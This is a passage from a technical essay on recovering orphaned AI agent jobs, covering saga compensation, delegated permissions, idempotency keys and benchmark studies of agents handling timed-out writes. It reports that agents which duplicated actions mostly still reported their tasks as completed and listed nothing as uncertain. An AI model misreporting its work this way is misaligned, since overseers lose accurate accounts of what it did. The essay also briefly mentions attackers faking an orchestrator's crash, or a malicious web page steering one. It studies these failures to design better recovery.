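That holds only if the company can retract the invitations at no cost. If retracting them would cost r euros in apologies and lost goodwill, undoing is better when p is below r/(210 + r), which is 0.30 when r is €90. If the company learns only after 18:00 that it doesn't want the workshop, and the hotel keeps its €300, undoing at 14:10 would have been better for any p below about 0.59, even if retracting the invitations cost nothing.

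At 14:10 the coordinator doesn't know whether the venue has the money. Let q be the chance that it does, and assume that repeating the request can't charge the company twice. With free retraction again, undoing is better when

p < 500(1 − q) / (210 + 500(1 − q)).

If q is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.54. So at p = 0.6, the coordinator should finish if it doesn't know whether the venue received the deposit request, but undo if it learns, perhaps by phoning the venue, that the request never arrived.

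A call to the events manager is worth more. If she answers before 18:00, the company pays €60 when it doesn't want the workshop and nothing when it does. With the deposit unpaid, the expected costs are:

| p | Undo now | Finish now | Wait for her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | €105 | €392 | €42 |
| 0.5 | €135 | €280 | €30 |
| 0.7 | €165 | €168 | €18 |
| 0.9 | €195 | €56 | €6 |

Waiting is the cheapest option in every row, and it saves the most when undoing and finishing cost nearly the same. Neither booking becomes more expensive to cancel before 18:00, but the table leaves out the chance that another customer takes the hall in the meantime.

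If she hasn't answered by 17:30, the coordinator only has to decide about the hotel, because the flight's terms aren't about to change. It can cancel the room and keep the flight, which the company can cancel for €60 until the day before departure. If €100 of the rebooking cost is for the hotel, keeping the room has an expected cost of €300(1 − p) and cancelling it has an expected cost of €100p, so the coordinator should cancel the room if p is below 0.75.

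The coordinator's best evidence for p is probably how the orchestrator ended. A machine failure isn't evidence about whether the company wants a workshop, so p stays about where it was, perhaps 0.95. Finishing then costs €28 on average and undoing about €203. If the events manager stopped the orchestrator herself, p might be 0.2, and the average cost is then €90 for undoing and €448 for finishing. The saga log should therefore record who or what ended the orchestrator, and any reason given. A coordinator that has only noticed missing heartbeats can't tell these cases apart, although they call for opposite actions.

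### Why cancelling needs its own permission

Cancelling the hotel is a new act that may cost money and give up a booking the company wants. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that helps manage expenses and notices that a company is spending too much on software subscriptions. The company would likely want a person to approve before the agent cancels them. Similarly, permission to book travel doesn't obviously include permission to cancel it, especially when a different program made the booking.

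The runtime in *Agent libOS* records whether and how an outside effect could be rolled back, but treats that record only as evidence, not as permission to roll the effect back. It has no interface for compensation yet. Any future one would need to be a new protected operation, with its own authority, its own check on where data may go and its own audit record.

Under the runtime's existing rules for protected operations, a request to cancel the hotel would have to pass six checks:

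- The process making the request is still alive.
- It holds a capability, which is a permission for a particular kind of action on a particular resource.
- The action is within the limits set for the whole task.
- A fixed policy or a person allows it.
- Enough of the resource budget remains.
- The call goes through one of the runtime's own controlled operations.

The cancellation must pass every check. If a manager approves it but the coordinator has no capability for it, the runtime blocks it. The crashed orchestrator fails the first check, so nobody else can use its permissions. In *Agent libOS*, a record of an earlier permission never counts as a permission, so a saga log entry that reads "cancel booking QX7F2M" describes what to do but doesn't allow anyone to do it. The data check also applies, because cancelling means sending a booking reference and perhaps a traveller's name to the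 airline.

Starting a new copy of the orchestrator from a saved snapshot wouldn't restore all its permissions. *Agent libOS* compares the saved permissions with the current ones and removes any that have expired or been revoked, as well as any that allowed only a limited number of uses. This is a sensible precaution with the deposit, but it could mean that the new orchestrator isn't allowed to cancel the hotel booking the old one made.

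In its own evaluation, the runtime had no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases. These results are encouraging for the checks but are not evidence about compensation.

*Always-On Agents* warns of the opposite problem, in which a stored credential keeps granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. The survey treats authority (what permits a stored item to influence an action) and recoverability (whether anyone can roll back the decisions it affected) as separate properties. An orphaned job needs both, but little of the literature covers the combination. None of the survey's 27 works with a rollback mechanism scores rollback after authority has lapsed. The survey doesn't claim to cover the whole field, so some commercial products may do better. Still, nobody seems to have measured how often a recovery fails because the permission it needs has expired.

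Security staff can easily cause this problem by accident. If they see an orchestrator misbehaving, they will rightly revoke its login. If the coordinator uses the same login, the company also loses its only automatic way to cancel the hotel. Giving the coordinator its own credentials from the start avoids this.

### A permission to compensate, granted in advance

The events manager could settle the matter when the job starts, by granting a permission that takes effect only if the orchestrator disappears. For workshop-31 it might look like this:

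| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Granted by | the events manager, directly to the recovery coordinator |
| Takes effect | when the orchestrator has stopped and the coordinator holds the current claim on the saga |
| Allows | cancelling the bookings made under workshop-31-T1 and workshop-31-T2 |
| Spending cap | €60 in fees, plus at most €150 in expected rebooking costs |
| Expires | at 18:00 today for the hotel; the day before departure for the flight |
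| Excludes | new bookings, payments and messages to customers |
| Afterwards | report each cancellation and fee to the events manager |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, describes a similar record, or scope, for ordinary work. A scope can list the tools the model may use, a latest time, a maximum cost and other constraints. It must also include a shutdown timer, after which the model takes no further action until somebody confirms a new scope. Such a timer can prevent cleanup. If the workshop's timer ended at 15:00, the subagent couldn't cancel the hotel at 17:30. Its permission to compensate therefore has to last longer than its permission to book.

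The first row of the table matters for a similar reason. Many systems derive a delegated permission from the delegator's own. If the coordinator's right to cancel came from the orchestrator, revoking the orchestrator's rights could remove it too. A grant directly from the events manager doesn't have this weakness.

Advance permission carries risks. Anyone who can make a healthy orchestrator look dead, perhaps by blocking its heartbeats, could get the company's travel cancelled without stealing a password. *Always-On Agents* lists rollback among the new targets for attackers. A cap on fees gives limited protection, because cancelling the hotel is free before 18:00 and would pass any cap, even if it gave up the last room in town. The table therefore includes rebooking costs, although the coordinator can only estimate them.

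The permission may also be out of date by the time anyone uses it. The events manager may have promised a customer at 13:30 that the workshop would go ahead, and the log would not show it. The coordinator should at least look for newer instructions and warn her a few minutes before it cancels anything. A permission can also expire between the request and the cancellation, so the company has to decide at which of those moments it must be valid.

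### The rules that developers give their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each use a published document to train their models' behaviour, and both documents cover delegation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbids a model to start subagents unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. A model that delegates must ensure that its subagents, and any subagents of theirs, work under the same scope and obey later changes to it, including requests to stop. If the model can't finish a job within its scope, it has to ask. It must never act outside the scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

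One of OpenAI's examples shows how strict this is. A user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a scope with a $4,000 budget, the user's saved travel account and 24 hours to complete the reservations. The scope doesn't mention cancellations. On a strict reading, an orphaned subagent with this scope would break the rules if it cancelled a hotel at 17:55 to save its user €300. One more line permitting cancellations would solve the problem, provided somebody thought to include it beforehand.

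OpenAI's rules on side effects are closer to how sagas work. Under these rules, a model should prefer actions that it can easily reverse on its own. Before an irreversible action, it should prepare for the plan to fail or the system to shut down abruptly, whether from a crash or a request to stop. The suggested precautions include backups, dry runs and a clear record of what the model did and how to reverse it or limit the damage, which is most of what a saga log contains.

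When the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants the model to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. For the workshop, that supports waiting while the bookings are cheap to cancel, and it counts heavily against paying the deposit on a guess. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes these rules as covering agents that fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The rules are still statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow them.

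*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic wrote mainly for the model itself, says that when one Claude model directs others, it acts as their operator or user, meaning someone whose instructions they should normally follow. It treats what the subagents send back as information, not as instructions. If the orchestrator crashes, the subagents have therefore lost the party that was instructing them. A person or another program can take over, because under the constitution the role depends on a party's position in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is.

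The orphan then needs to know whether a message from a supposed new orchestrator is genuine. Askell and colleagues want more caution towards instructions that unlock behaviour than towards those that restrict it. By that principle, the workshop subagent could reasonably obey an unverified message to hold the invitations, but should check before obeying one to pay the venue. A message to cancel the hotel is harder to classify, because it resembles a request for restraint but would destroy a booking. The subagent should probably treat it like the request to pay.

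Askell and colleagues want Claude to comply when Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause or stop. They call this a "null action", consider it rarely harmful and value it as a safety mechanism. They also say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Both points apply to the workshop, because doing nothing costs the company nothing at 14:10 but may cost it €300 at 17:59. The passage about the null action also assumes that somebody has asked the model to stop, whereas an orphaned subagent may have received no message at all.

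### What the law asks of an agent whose authority has ended

The law also has rules for human agents who lose their principals halfway through a job. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, requires agents to stay within their actual authority. A principal can revoke that authority, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. A sharp fall in p would be such a change.

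Under India's Contract Act of 1872, when an agent's authority ends, so does the authority of any subagents the agent appointed, but for each subagent only once they know of it. On that rule, an orphaned subagent that learned its orchestrator had lost its authority couldn't simply carry on. But if the principal dies or becomes of unsound mind, the agent must still take all reasonable steps to protect the interests entrusted to it. In an emergency, an agent may also do whatever a person of ordinary prudence would do in their own affairs to protect the principal from loss.

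The German Civil Code covers the closest human equivalent of a crashed orchestrator, an agent who dies in the middle of a job. If the death ends the mandate, the agent's heirs must inform the principal without delay. If waiting would be dangerous, they must also continue the work until the principal can make other arrangements, and the law treats the mandate as still in force until then.

Together, these rules suggest telling the principal at once, protecting what is already there and making no new commitments. For the workshop, that means messaging the events manager at 14:10 and not paying the deposit on the company's behalf. Cancelling the hotel shortly before 18:00 might count as protecting her interests, but only if she can't be reached, and a program that can send a text message in a second will rarely lack a way to ask.

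The law also protects outsiders who deal with an agent. Under the *Restatement*, a principal can remain bound by a former agent's actions for as long as outsiders reasonably believe that the agent still has authority. If similar reasoning applied to software, a booking that the subagent made at 14:05 could bind the company even if its permission ended at 14:02. Besides revoking permission internally, the company would need to cut off the subagent's login or tell the hotel.

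The rules for human agents don't apply directly to the subagent, because the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The duties therefore fall on the company or on whoever runs the software for it. The rules are still a useful model for writing permissions, because they come from long experience with the same problem.

### Which default to choose

The coordinator needs a default for when nobody answers. Garcia-Molina and Salem's design undoes an unfinished saga unless there is a save-point to continue from, and there is a good argument for doing the same here. The company asked for a whole workshop and never agreed to half of one. Undoing the work costs a known €60 in fees and stops abandoned bookings from piling up when many agents crash at once. The best objection is that this default lets a program with little information about the plan destroy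 work the principal may still want. Undoing is also awkward after a deliberate stop, because the cancellations are further actions by a system that somebody has just tried to halt.

Stopping and reporting keeps both options open and leaves the choice to the person who knows what the workshop is for. This is hard to fault when waiting does no harm, but deadlines can pass during the wait, and people have limited attention. A company that runs a thousand jobs a day and orphans one in a hundred would send its staff ten urgent questions daily. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm too many trivial actions may start approving everything by habit, and I see no reason why recovery alerts would be different.

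Finishing the work follows the principal's last known instruction, which a hardware failure does not withdraw. It is also usually the cheapest course once the deposit has gone through. But somebody may have stopped the orchestrator because of the plan itself. If a malicious web page had misled the orchestrator into booking the wrong venue, a coordinator that finished the job would be completing the attacker's work, and neither the deposit nor the invitations can be taken back.

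The most defensible default seems to be to stop and report first, with a fallback shortly before each deadline. At 14:10, the coordinator would stop starting new steps and contact the venue and the events manager. If it had no answer by 17:30, it would cancel the hotel if a person had stopped the orchestrator and it had permission to cancel. After an ordinary crash, it would keep the room, which at p = 0.95 means an average loss of €15. It would pay the deposit or send the invitations only if the events manager had agreed in advance that it could finish the job without her.

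## What if nobody knows whether the last action took effect?

At 14:10 the saga log still shows no reply to the €500 deposit request. Either the venue never acted on the request, or it took the money and the reply got lost, or the request is still on its way, perhaps in a queue at the venue's payment company, and will take effect in a minute or an hour. A request that takes effect after its sender has stopped waiting is called a late commit.

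The venue's terms rule out a refund, but to see how compensation works, suppose they allowed one on the day of payment. The coordinator could then pay again, cancel the deposit, or assume that the payment failed.

| What happened to the request | Pay again as a new request | Cancel the deposit | Assume it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| it never took effect | one deposit | nothing to cancel | no deposit |
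| it took effect and the reply got lost | two deposits | the venue refunds it | €500 gone without the company knowing |
| it is still in flight | two deposits, once it lands | nothing to cancel yet; the venue takes €500 later | €500 goes later without the company knowing |

Cancelling can go wrong whether or not the request took effect. If it didn't, a cancellation written as "pay back €500" would give the company money it had never paid. If the payment went through but the reply got lost, the coordinator has to identify the payment without a receipt.

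The late commit is worse because nothing looks wrong. The cancellation finds no deposit and reports success, because a compensation registered before its action has to succeed even when there is nothing to undo. The coordinator closes the saga at 14:11. At 14:13 the original request goes through and the venue takes €500, but the log lists the job as fully compensated, so nobody is looking for a payment. The software architecture site arc42 calls this a timeout race, in which a charge goes through after its refund, and recommends testing for it by delivering a compensation before the action it compensates for.

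### Repeating the request under its original key

If the company still wants the hall, the coordinator can repeat the request with the idempotency key from the first attempt, workshop-31-T3. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, once Stripe starts work on a request, it saves the response under the request's key. If a second request arrives with the same key, Stripe returns the saved response and doesn't charge again. It returns an error if the details of the two requests differ, so a successor that changed the amount to €550 would get an error instead of making a second payment.

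This works in all three cases. If the first request never took effect, the repeat pays the deposit. If the reply was lost, the repeat returns it. If the first request is still on its way, the repeat pays the deposit, and the original doesn't pay it again when it arrives because its key has already been used.

The protection expires. Stripe can remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. The billing service described in Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. With that window, a successor that found the log at 14:40 could pay a second deposit even with the correct key. The same could happen if the coordinator repeated the request at 14:10 and the original arrived at 15:00, because the service would no longer recognise them as the same request. The saga log should therefore record when each key expires.

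Repeating a request may also fail to show whether the action took effect. In the older version of Stripe's interface, if the saved response is a 500, the general code for a server error, every repeat returns the same 500. In the newer version, Stripe tries to finish the failed work when the client repeats the request. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, if Stripe rejects a request before starting work, for example because of an invalid login, it saves nothing, and the client can fix the problem and try again.

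Repeating the request doesn't by itself help a coordinator that wants to undo the job, because a successful repeat always leaves the deposit paid. If the deposit were refundable the same day, the coordinator could repeat the request until it got a receipt, then ask for the money back. While the key remained valid, the original request couldn't take the money again if it arrived late. But the workshop's deposit is non-refundable, so if the original request had never gone through, repeating it would spend money the coordinator couldn't recover.

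### Making the provider refuse a late original

The provider can also record the cancellation. Apache Seata, an open-source framework for transactions that span several services, does this in its version of try-confirm-cancel. The project's *Alibaba Seata Resolves Idempotence, Dangling, and Empty Rollback Issues in TCC Mode* describes a table that each participating service keeps in its own database and that can hold only one row for each step of each job.

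When a request to reserve something arrives, the service inserts a row marked "tried" and makes the reservation, both in one local transaction. When a cancellation arrives, the service looks for that row. If it finds the row, it changes the mark to "rolled back" and releases the reservation. If there is no row, the cancellation has nothing to undo. Seata calls this an empty rollback. In that case, the service inserts a row marked "suspended" and reports success.

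If the original request arrives after the cancellation, the service tries to insert its "tried" row and fails because the "suspended" row is already there. The reservation belongs to the same local transaction, so it fails too. The cancellation's lookup locks the row in case both requests arrive at nearly the same moment. Another Apache Seata mode guards against the same problem by putting a marker in its undo log.

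The table is off by default, so developers have to switch it on. The marker also has to remain until every copy of the request has arrived. Seata's code queues the marker for clean-up after rejecting one late request, so another copy that arrives after the clean-up could still be accepted.

The main limitation for the workshop is that the marker has to be in the venue's database, where a customer can't put it. The company could keep a similar marker in its own gateway. That marker would stop a deposit request still waiting on the company's side, but not one already sent at 14:01.

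### Why checking first is not enough

A coordinator might ask the venue for today's deposits and pay only if the company's isn't listed. That works if the request never took effect or the reply got lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proved that it can't work for every late commit.

The proof compares a world where the deposit request never takes effect with one where it takes effect at time δ after the timeout. The venue's records may lag behind its payments by up to λ. The request has no key, and sending it twice means paying twice. The coordinator can follow any rule that depends only on what it observes.

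Suppose the rule is certain to get the deposit paid within time T in the world where the first request never takes effect. The only way to do that is to send the request again at some point before T. Now take the other world, with

δ > T + λ.

Before it sends the second request, the coordinator sees the same things in both cases: a timeout, then records with no payment in them. So it must send the second request in this case too. The original request then goes through, and the company has paid twice.

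For example, if the rule always pays within 10 minutes and the records lag by 3 minutes, any original payment that goes through more than 13 minutes after the timeout results in a second payment. A more capable model or more frequent checks won't help, because the original payment isn't in the records yet when the rule pays. The rule can avoid paying twice only if it sometimes leaves the deposit unpaid, for instance by handing the problem to a person.

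A known time limit can resolve this uncertainty. Suppose the venue guarantees to drop any request it hasn't processed within 5 minutes of sending, and its records lag by 3 minutes. The deposit request went out at 14:01, so if the records at 14:09 show no payment, that request will never produce one. The coordinator can then safely pay again or close the saga. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

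Li also proved that keys are sufficient if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The client keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one copy takes effect. Every copy, including any the network makes, carries that key, so at most one does. Expiring keys break the at-most-once condition, so the guarantee holds only if the key outlasts every copy of the request.

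When a provider offers no key, marker or time limit, the periodic sweep can still find the €500 that the venue took at 14:13 by comparing the log with the provider's records. This is called reconciliation. It can't prevent the payment, but it lets the company complain while the venue still remembers the booking. The coordinator should keep the deposit marked as unknown in the log, so that the sweep continues to look for it after the rest of the job is closed.

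### What agents do when a write times out

To find out how agents handle these cases, Li built LIMBO, a sandbox that simulates six services (social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment). Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers, some in a minimal program and some in three commercially used agent programs.

In a typical LIMBO task, the agent must announce a software release on two platforms, open a ticket and email a summary. LIMBO attaches a fault to one of these writes. The agent can read the services' records, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator who knows what happened. Its final report lists any operations it is unsure about. LIMBO scores the agent using a ledger of every effect, and a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it.

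The table shows how often agents duplicated an action, given that the fault occurred.

| Fault | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| the write succeeded and the reply got lost | a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| the write succeeded and the server reported an error | a 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| the write landed 90 seconds after sending | a timeout | 56% | about 70% |
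| the network delivered the request twice | success | 74% | 75% |

Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because a usage limit had stopped it from finishing its share of the tests.

The frontier models nearly always checked the records after a timeout. Checking worked when only the reply was lost, but it misled them when the request itself was delayed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5's request to post an announcement on LinkedIn timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again, then finished the other steps and reported the job as completed. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent had sent it.

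All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write still duplicated it. Nearly all of them were reading records with a documented lag, and they counted the lag from the error when they should have counted it from the moment the write took effect, which was unknown. Agents that never repeated the write produced almost no duplicates in 84 episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for late commits, at 25% (uncertainty range 13% to 42%). Given the same LinkedIn fault, it asked the operator instead of posting again.

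Agents duplicated actions in 13% of episodes when the action left no record they could check, compared with about 30% when it did. When there was no such record, the frontier models asked the operator 87% of the time. This is a good argument for phoning the venue, but LIMBO's operator always tells the truth, while a busy receptionist may not know about a queued payment.

Li measured these rates after deliberately causing a fault, so they don't show how often real payments go through late. Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the service's contract (what the service supports, such as keys). When checking could settle whether the action took effect, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. When it couldn't, the model accounted for 8% and the contract for 81%. The planned analysis combined all the faults. Li added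 this split later, so it is exploratory, but it is consistent with the proof.

### Keys, waiting and helpful software

In LIMBO's ordinary setup, only two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept one. Li then made all eleven accept a key and changed nothing else. Across the four models tested, agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and from 61% to 9% for late commits.

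The remaining duplicates show why anyone taking over a job needs each write's original key. None of the 432 late writes that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both ended in a duplicate. Li suggests that the surrounding software should fix one key for each intended action and override any other key the model supplies.

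Li also compared keys with waiting. The table gives the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once.

| Method | Write always 90 seconds late | Write 40 seconds to 2 hours late | Average time when delays varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent left to itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
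| wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| keys accepted on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| keys attached automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works very well when delays have a short, known limit. When delays vary a lot, even an hour's wait is less effective than using keys. The exact figures depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will miss some requests if they can be delayed indefinitely.

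Software meant to help with failed calls can make the results worse. A layer that silently repeated failed calls, as many programming tools do, cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because it had often created a duplicate before the model saw an error. Another layer told the model that it would check before allowing any repeat. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The layer's check couldn't detect a request in flight either. A recovery coordinator should therefore tell an agent that the outcome is unknown, without promising to resolve it.

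The wording of the task also affects how often agents duplicate actions. LIMBO's tasks end with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates under late commits rose from 58% to 71%. An orchestrator that delegates bookings and payments should probably include such a sentence.

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. If the travel subagent had paid the venue twice and then written "deposit paid" in the log, its successor would have had no reason to check for a second payment.

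### How much of recovery is the agent's doing?

A low recovery rate can mean that the agent was bad at the task even without a fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault, and counts recovery only among pairs in which the normal run succeeded.

The main study tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or moving a database to a new structure. Each normal run was paired with a faulted run, in which a write succeeded but its reply was lost. Across 2,880 pairs, the agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they completed the normal run, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the paired faulted runs.

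The gap is real, but it is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. In the simplest of the three recovery methods, the software around the model repeated any failed call up to three times. On five of the 12 workflows, nothing stopped a repeated call from taking effect again, and all 400 trials of this method on those workflows produced a duplicate. On other workflows, repeating the call did no harm, for instance because Git refuses to create the same release tag twice. Recovery was 53% with keys and 43% without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and only three of the workflows had a service that recognised the keys.

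Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which completed 79% of normal runs. With simple repetition, they recovered in 21% of cases, about half the small models' 43%. Using keys where services already supported them raised recovery to 33%. Making every service recognise keys raised it to 97%, with no duplicates. This agrees with Li's finding that the provider's interface matters more than the model, at least when software repeats calls automatically.

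They also tried a method that checks for the effect before repeating a call and, if it can't tell, doesn't repeat it. With the small models, it recovered in every pair where the normal run had succeeded. But the write had always taken effect in that test, so not repeating it was always correct. The result doesn't cover a deposit that may never have gone through.

A fault in the middle of a write was much harder to recover from. The researchers interrupted four multi-part workflows when some parts had taken effect and others hadn't. Repetition, keys and a local journal each recovered in 0% of cases. Checking first recovered in 26%, all from a single workflow, where the check showed that the new version of a service was already running and the method then directed traffic to it. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked all further work, and the method had no permitted way to remove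 it.

Two of the faults UndoBench lists matter directly for orphaned work: a client crash after receiving a reply but before saving it, and a fault during compensation. Sah and colleagues tested neither, and they say their test program couldn't reproduce the client crash faithfully. They also left out sagas as a recovery method because the agents in their tests had no compensating actions registered in advance, so UndoBench has no results on undoing.

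### Acting only on what is certain

A coordinator can also make progress while some uncertainty remains. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* describes software that keeps a list of every situation compatible with the evidence. Before each action, the software checks the effect in every listed situation and blocks the action if it could cause a new violation in any of them, even an unlikely one. After each reply, it removes the situations that the reply rules out.

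A new deposit payment without a key would be blocked, because it would be a duplicate if the first request had taken effect or was still in flight. The coordinator could still ask the venue for its records, or continue with any step that doesn't depend on whether the first payment went through.

The software issues a completion certificate only when the goal holds in every situation that is still possible and will still hold after all the requests already accepted have taken effect. It therefore can't close the saga at 14:11, when a payment may still be in flight. If nobody knows how long such a request can take, the software never issues a certificate. The job stays unresolved, and the software may hand it to a person. The researchers say a practical handoff should list the requests sent, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the work still to do, the permitted next actions and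 the resources already spent.

The same work also distinguishes between checking permission when a provider accepts a request and checking it when the provider carries the request out. Suppose the subagent's permission to pay ends at 14:05, the venue accepted its request at 14:02, and the money moves at 14:07. The payment is authorised if permission must be valid when the venue accepts the request, but unauthorised if it must be valid when the money moves. In the second case, only the venue can stop the payment, so revoking the subagent's login at 14:05 prevents it only if the venue checks permission again before taking the money.

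The researchers tested the method on 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28 of them, and three simpler methods, including a fixed set of rules, each completed 28 safely too. The planner ran up 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for the rules, but took about 9.5 seconds of computing in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules.

In a separate experiment, two small models run locally, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7 Flash, chose the actions. The same safety check blocked bad proposals in every run, and in half the runs the model also received the planner's recommended next action. The models completed 30 of 58 cases with a certificate when they had this advice and 9 when they didn't. Every case that succeeded without the advice also succeeded with it. The advice turned failure into success in all four cases with an expired key, but made no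 difference in 11 of the 19 types of task.

The effect is large, but it probably doesn't depend on the planner. The fixed rules had done equally well in the earlier test, so advice based on them might have helped the models just as much, but nobody tested this. The cases were also variations on tasks the researchers had used while developing the software.

A more serious limitation is that the planner started with a complete model of the provider. The model listed everything that could happen to the first request and every later attempt, including possible delays, and left unknown only which possibility was real. Nobody has such a list for the workshop's venue. The software stops if a reply fits none of the listed possibilities, but if the list omits the true situation and no reply reveals the omission, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

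### A successor that never sent the request

In all three sets of experiments, the agent that sent the request survived the fault. It still had the exact wording, the time of sending and any key it had used. A coordinator that takes over workshop-31 has only what the log contains. The measured recovery rates therefore can't show how well a successor would do, and I suspect they are too high for a successor with a poor log. The proofs still apply in full, because they depend on what the provider supports and what any client can observe.

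Li's most relevant finding here is that agents were safe when they reused the original key and usually created a duplicate when they couldn't. If the predecessor kept the key only in memory, its successor can't reuse it and risks creating a duplicate.

A restarted program may be able to recompute the idempotency key. Sah and colleagues derived each key by hashing the task's identifier, the tool's name and the details of the call, so an identical call gets an identical key even if the program saved nothing. But if the model rewrites "Deposit, main hall" as "Main hall deposit", the key changes and the payment may go through twice. The method also treats two identical calls within a task as one action, which is wrong if the company meant to buy two identical tickets. Stripe suggests random keys, which avoid accidental matches but can't be recomputed, so the software has to log each key before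 sending the call.

If the key is permanently lost, the coordinator shouldn't pay again with a new one. It can search the venue's records by payer, amount and date, and a match shows that the payment went through. If it finds nothing and the venue has a time limit, it can search again once the limit has passed. If there is no limit, someone has to phone the venue and ask whether the payment is queued and whether the staff can stop it. If the staff can't tell and the company still wants the hall, the company can ask the venue to agree to return one deposit if two arrive, and then pay again.

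## Can a language model work out the compensation by itself?

Nobody wrote the workshop's cancellations in advance, so it is tempting to leave them to a language model. A model that can find and book a hotel can presumably cancel one too. But undoing a half-finished job involves four separate tasks:

- noticing that the job needs compensating
- choosing the action that reverses each step
- filling in that action's inputs
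- running the actions in a safe order

For the workshop, this means recognising that the job has failed, finding the airline's cancellation tool, giving it QX7F2M rather than the hotel's reference, and cancelling the hotel before the flight. If a model did each task correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right about 81% of the time.

SagaLLM and RAC both use sagas for language-model agents, but they divide these tasks differently between the model and ordinary code. The SagaLLM column is based partly on an account by RAC's developers, who had to repair SagaLLM's code to test it.

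| Task | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | tool errors, and models that check other agents' work | code that catches tool errors, with optional checks by a model |
| Choosing the inverse | a model, while it writes the workflow | a developer or the tool's description, otherwise a model |
| Filling in the inputs | a model | a developer's mapping, otherwise a model |
| Ordering the actions | a stack, in code that a model generated | fixed code that reads the log |

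### SagaLLM's plan and its stored state

SagaLLM plans a job completely before carrying it out. The main example in *SagaLLM* is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. A model proposes itineraries, the user picks one, and the system turns it into five bookings, each with its own cancellation. If the fourth booking, a hotel in Cologne, fails, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order. It then sends an error report to the planning stage, which revises the affected part of the trip.

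The system stores three kinds of state outside the model. Application state is the data the job works on, such as the hotel and its dates. Operation state records each action's inputs, outputs, status and compensating action, along with the model's reasons for its choice. Dependency state records which steps depend on others, and under what conditions. In the workshop example, the invitations would depend on both the venue and the flight being confirmed. After a failure, the system follows these links to find the affected steps.

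Saga logs don't usually store a model's reasons, but including them could help a successor. For example, a line explaining why the subagent chose a particular hotel would preserve a little of the purpose that was lost with the orchestrator's context.

SagaLLM also has separate validating agents, because its developers don't trust a model to check its own work. These agents look for missing fields, exceeded budgets, forgotten constraints and disagreements between agents. A serious problem triggers compensation, so SagaLLM can respond to a bad plan as well as to a failed tool. The validators work from short contexts, under 1,000 tokens each in one test, so they don't lose track of the rules.

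### What the SagaLLM tests covered

The tests, from March 2025, used four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, a planning benchmark by the same two researchers. Two are about a family's Thanksgiving dinner and two about a wedding. In one problem of each pair, a late flight or a traffic jam disrupts the plan and the agent has to make a new one.

In the wedding problem, a driver called Pat had reached the airport by 12:40. When the traffic alert came at 13:00, DeepSeek R1, working unaided, wrote a new schedule in which Pat was only then leaving for the airport. A recovery agent that made the same mistake with the workshop could plan as though nobody had bought the flight. Newer models may do better, but this mistake is a good reason to take the list of completed actions from a log that the model can't rewrite.

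SagaLLM's remedy was to store each person's location and constraints, return to the last saved state and reschedule from there. "Compensation" in these tests therefore meant changing a timetable. The tests involved no airline, hotel or payment service, not even a simulated one, so SagaLLM didn't undo any external effect. The Berlin trip illustrates the design but wasn't an experiment. The researchers also didn't remove the original agents, so they didn't test their claim about compensating without those agents.

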